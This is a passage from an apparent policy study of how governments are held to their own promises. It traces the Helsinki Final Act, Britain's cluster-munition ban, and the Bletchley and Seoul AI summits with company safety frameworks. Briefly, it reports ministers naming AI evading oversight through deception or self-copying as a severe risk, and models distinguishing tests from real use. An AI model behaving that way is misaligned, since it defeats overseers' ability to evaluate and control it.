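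That meeting opened in Madrid in November 1980 and lasted until September 1983, with a long break after Poland's government imposed martial law. More Western delegations were now willing to name prisoners. The delegates eventually agreed on new wording about trade unions and religious belief, and arranged specialist meetings on human rights and on contacts between people in East and West.

By the time the Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that Moscow host a conference on humanitarian questions. The American and British governments were reluctant to reward a country that still held political prisoners, and would agree only if its conduct improved. Over the next two years, Soviet officials freed hundreds of prisoners, let many more people emigrate and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. The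 Western governments then accepted the Moscow conference. The closing document of January 1989 also created a procedure by which any signatory could raise a case with another and expect an answer.

### How much of the collapse Helsinki explains

Thomas argues that the Final Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. In his view, this undermined one-party rule because Western governments kept asking about rights and citizens had a legitimate-sounding reason to organise. He doesn't claim that the Act was the only cause.

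Much else mattered too. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Poland and Hungary owed Western lenders more than they could comfortably repay. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that this material decline pushed Soviet leaders to retreat from the Cold War. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), gives more weight to Gorbachev's choices. The most important of these was probably his decision not to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989, since Soviet troops had ended earlier revolts in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

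The timing is evidence against a strong version of Thomas's claim. Citizens and foreign governments cited the Final Act constantly for a decade after 1975, yet by the early 1980s the Soviet authorities had jailed or exiled most of the monitors. When the authorities' conduct began to improve, the text was still the same, but the country had a new leader and its economy was in worse trouble.

Economic decline and a new leader do not fully explain the improvement, though. Gorbachev wanted trade, arms agreements and a better reputation in the West. A poorer or more liberal Soviet Union could have sought these in many ways, and it isn't obvious why it would have freed particular prisoners and issued exit visas to particular families. Western governments asked for those steps because they had said over ten years and three meetings that they would judge Soviet promises by them.

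The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the Final Act helped dissidents to organise and find allies and shaped what a reforming government had to do to win the West's trust. Nobody has shown that it produced the reforms or brought down the governments. Of the four steps of entrapment, the Soviet case had clearly reached the second by 1976, when people were citing the promise and naming breaches. The evidence for the third is mixed, because officials claimed to be complying while also denying that outsiders had any right to ask. The concessions made during the Vienna meeting are the best candidate for the fourth, though Gorbachev might well have made most of them anyway. Czechoslovakia's old rulers never reached the fourth step. They fell in late 1989, Havel became president that December, and, as in Chile, conduct changed most when new leaders took over.

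### Britain's "dumb" and "smart" cluster bombs

The British case is smaller, and the government's preference is easier to tell. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, many of which fail to go off on landing and kill or maim people later. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the defence minister Adam Ingram called the cluster bomb "a legal weapon that fulfils a legitimate military role" in Parliament, according to Hansard (2003). British artillery fired the Israeli-designed M85 around Basra in the same war.

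Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) is the main study of how the same government came to accept a ban five years later. It describes how campaigners used the government's own statements to narrow the position it could defend (rhetorical entrapment) and offered it the prospect of praise for leading the way (normative enticement).

Britain had joined the ban on anti-personnel landmines in the late 1990s and was proud of it. Hilary Benn, the international development secretary and a member of the cabinet, was one of the first people to use this record to challenge the government's policy on cluster munitions. In 2006 he wrote to colleagues that it was difficult to "hold so prominent a position against land mines" while defending cluster munitions, which left similar dangers behind. *International development secretary Hilary Benn says cluster bombs should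 be banned* reported on the leaked letter. *Britain joins talks aimed at banning cluster bombs* (Russell and Grice, 2006) credited Benn with the change of policy that followed in November, under which Britain would phase out its "dumb" cluster bombs and discuss limits on the weapons at the UN's existing forum for conventional arms.

The government set out this position in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2006) on 4 December. It said that it fully shared the widespread concerns about humanitarian harm, but that its forces might still have legitimate reasons to use the weapons. It said it would withdraw the dumb types by the middle of the next decade. A weapon counted as dumb if its bomblets could not discriminate between targets or could not destroy or deactivate themselves. Officials treated the M85 as a "smart" weapon because its bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism. Read literally, though,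 the definition also covered the M85, since its bomblets could not discriminate between targets.

Norway had meanwhile lost patience with the UN forum, where any major military power could block a decision, and invited governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008 to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians" (Borrie, 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). Britain could join without giving up the M85, because nobody had yet decided which weapons caused unacceptable harm.

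This looks like a textbook tactical concession, and there is some direct evidence of motive. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2010) listed leaked American embassy cables, one of which the *Guardian* summarised in the headline "Cluster bomb talks a tactical manoeuvre, UK says".

### Who quoted the government, and how it answered

The Cluster Munition Coalition was an international alliance of campaign groups with its main office in London. Its British members, especially Landmine Action and Oxfam, had good contacts in all the main parties and in the ministries. Oxfam also had leverage because it was working with the government on a proposed arms trade treaty, and could warn ministers that their position on cluster bombs was damaging Britain's claim to lead on arms control.

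Each concession gave these groups something new to quote. The MP Sir John Stanley had asked why withdrawing the dumb weapons should take until 2015. Ministers reviewed the date and, according to their evidence in UK Parliament's *Quadripartite Select Committee Written Evidence* (2007), announced on 20 March 2007 that they would withdraw the weapons at once. In Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK Moves Closer to Cluster Bomb Ban* (2007), campaigners welcomed the decision but objected to the exception for the M85, which had failed in large numbers in Lebanon the year before.

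Caton (2007) used the same method in *M85 Cluster Submunitions*, a motion he put before the House of Commons that June. He welcomed the government's admission that unexploded bomblets were a danger to civilians, then cited Human Rights Watch evidence of unexploded M85 bomblets in Basra, where British forces had fired them.

The government responded by adjusting its definitions. It also wanted to protect a second weapon, the M73 rocket carried by Apache helicopters. Officials had listed it as a cluster munition in 2006 but reclassified it in 2007, and campaigners publicised the contradiction through Amnesty International UK. Defence officials argued that each rocket held fewer than ten bomblets and that the pilot could see the target. Campaigners answered that one helicopter could carry 684 bomblets. These are the evasions that Schimmelfennig describes. They left the principle intact, because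 ministers had stopped arguing that the harm was acceptable and now argued only that their own weapons did not cause it.

In November 2007 Gordon Brown, who had become prime minister that summer, strengthened Britain's public commitment. Brown (2007), in *Speech to the Lord Mayor's Banquet*, said that Britain had "led the way" and wanted a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, repeating the key phrase of the Oslo Declaration. A month later, at a treaty conference in Vienna, researchers presented a detailed study of the M85, drawing on Norwegian tests and surveys of southern Lebanon. The study showed that the self-destruct mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable. According to Borrie, it made a strong impression on many delegates.

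After this, the argument for "smart" weapons was very hard to defend. The phrase "unacceptable harm" was no clearer, but campaigners could now say that one named weapon, which Britain owned and had used, did exactly what the prime minister wanted to ban.

### What changed inside the government

The Ministry of Defence wanted to keep both weapons, while the Foreign Office and the Department for International Development favoured the treaty. Campaigners and sympathetic MPs met the three responsible ministers over breakfast in January 2008. The defence secretary, Des Browne, insisted that the army needed the M85. Yet by the end of the meeting it was obvious that the government wanted to join the treaty, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, John Borrie's history for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In mid-May it was still unclear what Britain would do about either weapon.

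The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May. That morning *The Times* printed a letter from several retired generals who urged the government to give up its remaining stocks. The letter was the idea of Simon Conway, a former soldier who ran Landmine Action. Campaigners had also paid for a poll of nearly 2,000 adults, in which almost 80% said Britain should support a ban. Brown badly needed good news, because his party was about to lose a by-election in a seat it had won by 7,000 votes.

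On 21 May Brown's spokesperson announced that Brown had told the negotiators to work intensively for a ban. Brown had also asked the Ministry of Defence to make sure that the remaining weapons posed no risk to civilians. After this instruction, the ministry could no longer defend the M85 just by arguing that it was useful to soldiers. It had to show that the weapon was safe, and the evidence from Lebanon made that practically impossible.

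Within hours, campaigners welcomed the new statement and said they now expected Britain to give up both weapons. Two days later, Human Rights Watch (2008) contrasted Brown's words with the behaviour of British delegates in Dublin, who had "remained unmoved", and asked whether the announcement had been an "election gimmick".

On 28 May Brown agreed to ban every cluster munition in British service. Common Dreams' *UK Ready To Scrap Killer Cluster Bombs* (2008), a reprint of a *Guardian* report, described this as the end of a long dispute between the ministries. Defence officials put the cost of disposal at tens of millions of pounds. Britain also dropped its request for a phase-out period. It signed the treaty in December 2008 and ratified it in May 2010.

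UNIDIR's history places the decisive choice around 21 May, later than Petrova does. The date affects how much the government's earlier words can explain the decision. If ministers decided in the middle of the Dublin conference, the by-election, the poll and the generals' letter could have been enough to swing the decision. If they decided earlier, the promises and exchanges of 2007 would explain more of it.

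The short-term pressures themselves depended on the earlier promises. Walking out of the Dublin talks would have greatly embarrassed Brown because he had publicly asked for the ban that other governments were about to adopt.

Praise seems to have mattered too. In the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Brown Commits To Banning All Cluster Bombs* (2008), Oxfam's Anna Macdonald credited Britain with "strong humanitarian leadership" and urged Australia and Canada to follow. Shaming diplomats had worked less well. At a conference in Wellington that February, some campaigners waved placards reading "Shame on you!" at British and other delegates, who felt angry and besieged. UNIDIR's history suggests this deepened divisions when the talks depended on trust.

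Britain reached all four steps. The government defended the M85 from 2003 until early 2008 and then scrapped it. That defence is about as clear a record of prior preferences as a case like this can offer. The concession was modest, however, and Britain protected the interest it valued most. The treaty lets members take part in joint operations with states that have not signed, above all the United States. Campaigners opposed that article but failed to change it.

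### What the two cases share

Both cases share three features. These make entrapment possible but not likely, since the Soviet Union faced all three by the end of 1977 and kept jailing its critics for years.

- **A text specific enough to quote.** Neither text was precise throughout. "Unacceptable harm" is vague, and so is a promise to respect freedom of thought. Critics succeeded by tying the general words to facts that anyone could check, such as a named prisoner, a refused visa or an unexploded M85 in Basra.
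- **Domestic groups willing to quote it.** They had their own evidence and allies abroad, so officials did not control what people knew. British campaigners risked very little and had sympathisers in the cabinet. Soviet monitors risked prison and had no such allies until Gorbachev's time, which probably goes a long way to explain why one campaign took less than two years and the other more than ten.
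- **Scheduled occasions on which the government had to answer.** The Helsinki signatories met in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna. The states that met in Oslo held four more main conferences in fifteen months, while British ministers also faced questions in Parliament. For AI promises, the nearest international equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue. The cluster munitions talks had one further advantage, a deadline at which each government had to accept the ban or visibly refuse it. The Helsinki meetings had no such deadline, and a delegation could leave each of them having agreed only to come back.

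## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed on 1 November 2023. They endorsed it at a two-day summit at Bletchley Park that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called. About 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners attended. Critics in the Helsinki and cluster munitions cases succeeded by comparing official statements with facts that anyone could check. The Bletchley Declaration contains a strong warning that critics can quote, but it mentions very little conduct that they could check.

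### A strong warning and soft promises

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, the signatories say that frontier AI may create substantial risks through deliberate misuse or problems of control, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. In their strongest sentence, they warn of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the declaration the first international statement about the nature of such risks.

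The signatories were much more careful about what they would do:

| What the signatories said they would do | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Holding no meeting |
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Refusing all support, since there is no minimum |
| Build "respective risk-based policies" | Having no policy at all, though approaches "may differ" |
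| Intensify cooperation and act "as appropriate" | Very little, since each government decides what is appropriate |
| Encourage developers to be open about dangerous capabilities | Very little, since encouragement is enough |

The Declaration uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times in about two pages. It sets no thresholds and requires no reports. Its most specific passage, on safety testing, assigns the responsibility to developers. A government could let a company release a powerful model without testing and still not contradict any sentence it had endorsed. The UK Government, which hosted the summit, also claimed little for the text, and its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists one main commitment, to work together on a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

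The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes", and Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, used the summit as an example of "pageantry", in which leaders produce symbolic declarations instead of enforceable rules. These criticisms are fairer to the declaration's promises than to its warning about catastrophic harm. A government that has endorsed that warning cannot easily dismiss such harm as science fiction later, and its critics can ask what it has done to prevent it. British ministers gave campaigners a similar opportunity in 2006 when they said they shared the concerns about cluster munitions. But critics who can quote only a warning can accuse a government of inconsistency, not of breaking a promise.

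The next day, 2 November, some of the countries and the leading AI companies made a firmer commitment, agreeing that governments should test new models before release. The countries promised, "depending on their circumstances", to develop their own capacity for testing, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Sunak described the governments involved as "like-minded". Britain did not list China among them, although Beijing said, according to The Japan Times (2023), that its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's senior meeting.

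Participants also discussed much more demanding ideas. Several said that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments should presume powerful models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, or should start testing during training. The chair's summary records these ideas as topics for later summits. The organisers therefore knew what clear obligations might look like, but the governments did not include any in the Declaration.

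### Why Britain and the United States joined

Britain's main motive was to lead. In June, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) described Sunak's plan to present the country as a possible base for a global regulator. After the signing, Sunak said in the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that Britain was "once again leading the world". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he had also argued that making Britain a leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

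The government wanted to do this without new laws. Sunak said in the same speech that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. A declaration about shared understanding suited that position.

The United States wanted to lead too. Kirsten Allen, Vice President Kamala Harris's press secretary, announced beforehand that Harris's trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI (Allen 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*). On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. Two days later, as the summit opened at Bletchley, Harris announced an American AI safety institute from the US embassy in London. She said the administration intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for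 global policy" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted a British academic who thought the Americans had "cut across the summit". It also quoted the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who told delegates that countries must cooperate but "we will compete as nations". Officials on both sides denied any tension. Either way, the Declaration committed the United States to less than the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier, so the country gave up nothing by endorsing it.

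### China's reasons

China gained a place at the summit despite opposition. Former prime minister Liz Truss had urged Sunak to withdraw the invitation, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), and Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. At the opening, Wu shared a stage with Raimondo and the British technology secretary. Ten days later, Ambassador Zheng Zeguang wrote in an article republished by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), that China was "an advanced AI power" and that the time had come for it to present its own vision.

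That vision was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched on 18 October, a day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips. In the English version from China's Ministry of Commerce, the government opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Wu made a milder version of the argument at Bletchley, saying that countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size, according to Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation promoted the initiative there and asked for developing countries to have more say.

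The Chinese press treated taking part as an achievement in itself. In Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), Chinese experts said a future model for handling AI risks was forming with China's participation. However, Britain's handling of the second day limited the recognition China received.

Some Chinese officials may also have been worried about the technology. Chinese scientists joined a public appeal about advanced AI around the time of the summit. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) cites Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, as saying it would not be surprising if the scientists had cleared the appeal with officials first. This is an outsider's guess, and the evidence for the diplomatic motive is much stronger. The two motives are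 compatible, though, and Xi's initiative did call for testing AI systems according to their level of risk.

### The EU and the smaller states

The best evidence of the EU's motives is its legislative calendar. It was then negotiating the final form of its AI Act, which Bloomberg reported was expected to become law by the end of the year. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Because the EU was about to bind companies by law, it could endorse a non-binding text without changing its plans. GZERO Media (2023) noted that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attended. Staying away would have left the discussion of frontier models to the UK and the US.

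Several middle-sized states wanted a role in the work that followed. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits, and a South Korean spokesperson called South Korea "a world leader in technologies like AI". Singapore agreed to work with Britain on testing models, and its minister, Josephine Teo, said in the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that governments had an obligation to make sure AI was deployed safely. Germany was less enthusiastic about the institute and said only that it was "interestedly taking notice".

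The poorer signatories, among them Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had different concerns. Participants pointed out that developing countries often lack the hardware and software to build AI but will still feel its effects. The final text has passages on the digital divide and on helping such countries build capacity. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation were also among the partners that announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. The package therefore included something for states with no frontier companies, though this does not prove that any government signed for the money.

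By the signing calculation in the first section, all these governments had almost nothing to lose by signing and there was almost no chance that anyone would hold them to the text, so even a small benefit was enough to justify it. New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit and too late to appear in the photograph.

### Whether it was a concession at all

The Declaration easily meets one condition for a tactical concession, since it required very little of anyone.

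It is harder to say whether the signatories accepted the norm, because that depends on which norm is meant. Most of the larger powers already accepted that governments should study the dangers of frontier AI and try to reduce them. The American order, the EU's draft law and Xi's initiative all suggest this, and Britain had been building a team to do this since the spring. Far fewer accepted that governments should force developers to prove their models safe. Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said during the summit that no AI bill was planned for the coming session of Parliament. The Declaration does not include this stronger norm, so no government conceded it by signing.

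The remaining condition for a tactical concession is pressure, and the declaration fits it poorly. Pinochet's government released prisoners because foreign governments and the UN were accusing it of torture, which it wanted to continue. No comparable campaign was accusing Indonesia, Switzerland or Chile of endangering people with frontier models. Most signatories had no company near the frontier and nothing to defend. Britain proposed a subject, invited other states and persuaded them to agree that it mattered, which looks like agenda-setting and not a tactical concession.

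Scientists had been pressing governments hard all year. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. At the end of May, hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 7 June and cited that warning. In a September answer to the UK Parliament, the government noted "growing concern" about the safety of frontier models. In October, Sunak quoted the May statement and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when the developers themselves were worried.

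The timing suggests that pressure from scientists influenced Britain. The pressure was unusual because the scientists were mostly asking governments to start doing something, and ministers welcomed the request. Sunak quoted the critics approvingly instead of denying what they said, so the spiral model's denial phase is missing.

The demand for a pause is the exception. The United States, China and Britain all wanted frontier development to continue, and the signatories to the Declaration acknowledged the danger without mentioning a pause. One can read this as a concession that somewhat weakened a harder demand. That reading is plausible for Britain, whose government was responding to the warnings while resisting regulation. But agenda-setting is the better description, because there is little evidence that American or Chinese officials saw the text this way, and practically none that officials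 from the other signatories did.

Critics can still use the Declaration to entrap its signatories. They can hold governments even to statements that nobody pressured them to make, as applicants to the EU did with its members' rhetoric about an open Europe. British campaigners have since quoted the Bletchley text in arguing for binding law. But the weak pressure of 2023 does mean that most signatories had no domestic group ready to use the text the day after they signed it, whereas in Chile the church office in Santiago had been ready.

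### Results that Britain had already planned

The Bletchley summit led to two lasting institutions: Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and the International AI Safety Report. Supporters of the Declaration sometimes count them as its results.

The AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced in April 2023 to spread the use of AI in the economy and public services as well as make it safer. By June, when the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the taskforce's chair, ministers were giving more prominence to safety research. Hogarth recalled in an AI Safety Institute progress report that the technology department then employed a single AI researcher. Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October, six days before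 anyone endorsed the Declaration, and the government launched the institute on 2 November.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) began testing models before release within eight months of starting work, according to an earlier report from the institute, and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for decisions to release one. The American institute was not a product of the Declaration either. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans months earlier.

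The International AI Safety Report can more plausibly be called a result of the summit. Sunak proposed it in the October speech, modelling it on the UN's climate panel, and on 2 November all the countries present agreed to support it. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, and the participating countries named experts to advise it. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition warned, among other things, that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities harder to find before release.

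The report was probably taken seriously outside Britain because it involved experts nominated by China, the United States and some two dozen other governments. Britain could have paid Bengio to write such a report without a summit, but it could not have supplied those experts itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the UN's plan for its own scientific panel on AI built on the British-funded report. However, the countries agreed to the report separately, a day after the Declaration, which does not mention it. At most, the Declaration's promise to build a shared scientific understanding made it awkward for them to refuse the report.

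The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported that a government insider had told the *Financial Times* before the summit that the organisers wanted a communiqué on the risks, a safety institute, an international research panel and a host for the next summit. They got all four. The Declaration was planned alongside the institute and the panel, and there is no sign that it caused them. Britain's follow-through was compliance of a sort, but not entrapment, because it had already said it would do these things.

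The organisers had also listed the next summit, but it affected other governments more. The signatories agreed to meet again in 2024, when someone could ask what they had done since Bletchley. South Korea hosted that meeting in May 2024, and it led to firmer commitments from companies and an international network of safety institutes.

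## The Seoul commitments of 2024

Six months after Bletchley, South Korea and Britain hosted a second AI summit in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments endorsed three texts, and a group of companies agreed to a fourth. The companies made much firmer promises than the governments did, and critics later used one of those promises against Google.

### Who promised what

| Text | Who agreed to it | Most testable promise |
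|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (21 May) | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes |
| Statement of Intent on safety science (annexed to the Declaration) | The same leaders | Develop an international network on AI safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May) | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the next summit, in France |
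| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (21 May) | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by the next summit |

The ten countries that endorsed the leaders' texts were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not sign the statement. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' text.

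Governments associated themselves only loosely with the companies' promises. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders only "note" these commitments, and no government undertook in any of the three texts to check whether the companies kept them.

### The thresholds that governments did not agree

A threshold here is a level of capability or risk at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help in making chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To turn either into a threshold, governments would have to agree on a measurement and a limit. For weapons, they might measure how much more often novices succeed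 at a laboratory task with the model than without it, and decide how large a difference is too large.

The ministers worded their promise cautiously. In the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, with the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described this more boldly, saying that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Journalists accepted the bolder version, as in the Computer Weekly headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

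When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, the 27 governments had not agreed on thresholds, and as far as the public record shows, they have not published a joint set since. The British and American governments that had endorsed the statement had both left office before the summit.

It would be hard to prove that anyone broke a promise, because a government that sent an official to one workshop could say it had pursued its ambition. Still, the ministers did not deliver the product they had named and set a date for, which was a more specific goal than most in the Bletchley Declaration.

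This also weakened the companies' promises. They had agreed to set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Without a shared standard, each company has largely decided for itself what risk is intolerable.

### The network of safety institutes

The leaders did better with their other promise. They announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The institutes founded one that November, with nine countries and the EU as members. Germany and Italy signed the Statement but did not join separately from the EU, and Kenya joined without having signed. The heads of the institutes said in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* that they would work towards a common technical approach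 to research, testing and guidance.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) focused on the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

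The network's published work is technical. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, introduced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. The members presented shared testing methods as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption" in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. This is a more commercial reason than the concern about catastrophic risks at Bletchley. They met again in Seoul in 2026 and issued guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

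The institutes are working out how to measure a capability, which thresholds would require because two governments cannot apply the same limit if they test for it differently. But the ministers had promised to work on the political decision of how much of a capability is too much.

The United States is the most interesting member because it stayed after a government much less keen on AI safety took office. The network's new name may have made staying easier, though this is a guess. Otherwise, governments kept their promise to form the network without having to be pressed. Several already had institutes when they signed, and the leaders were mostly endorsing work under way.

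The governments' promises barely reach the first of the four steps of entrapment. The ambition to develop a network was too vague for governments to break, and they fulfilled it anyway. The threshold promise was just clear enough for a critic to ask in February 2025 where the proposals were, but there is little sign that anyone made ministers answer. The Call for Control and the Paris Call of autumn 2026 cite the Seoul commitments, but they came more than eighteen months after the deadline.

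### What the companies published

The UK government's list of the original 16 companies includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral AI and South Korea's Samsung. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax joined later.

Each of them promised to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing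 risks. But they could withhold sensitive commercial information, and they could change their approaches as the science developed if they published their reasons.

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI seem to have worked to the deadline, since all four published in the first half of February 2025, though xAI published only a draft.

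In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list, the organisation named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The list did not shame the six into publishing. All of them were still missing when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the field. Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no public framework in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July 2026. (Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so one may exist that the public cannot read.)

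Assessors gave the published frameworks poor marks:

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is severe, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. They estimate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which is a better guide to what was feasible. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining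 how much risk they would accept, which was a central part of what they had promised at Seoul.

A panel of seven outside experts sets the institute's grades. These grades are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the institute is a campaign group that has called for a pause and it took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI. Both assessments also rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a company could do well by publishing a detailed document and then ignoring it, while one with careful private practices would do badly if its document were thin.

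The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do, and OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The text the companies signed at Seoul makes no exception for competition and lets approaches change because the science is progressing. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised to publish their reasons for any change.

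### The letter to Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, without publishing a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a report with the full launch. Six days later Fortune (2025) reported that Google, by not publishing the report, had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

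Google published a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. It contained only a brief section on safety. On 28 April the company added 17 pages of results, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME. Google mentioned outside testers in the update but did not name them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Its volunteers had emailed their representatives, and 60 parliamentarians signed, a number that later rose to 63. They came from at least ten parties and sat in the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, had defended the M85 against campaigners in 2008, when he was defence secretary and known as Des Browne. He now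 warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google "treat these commitments as optional".

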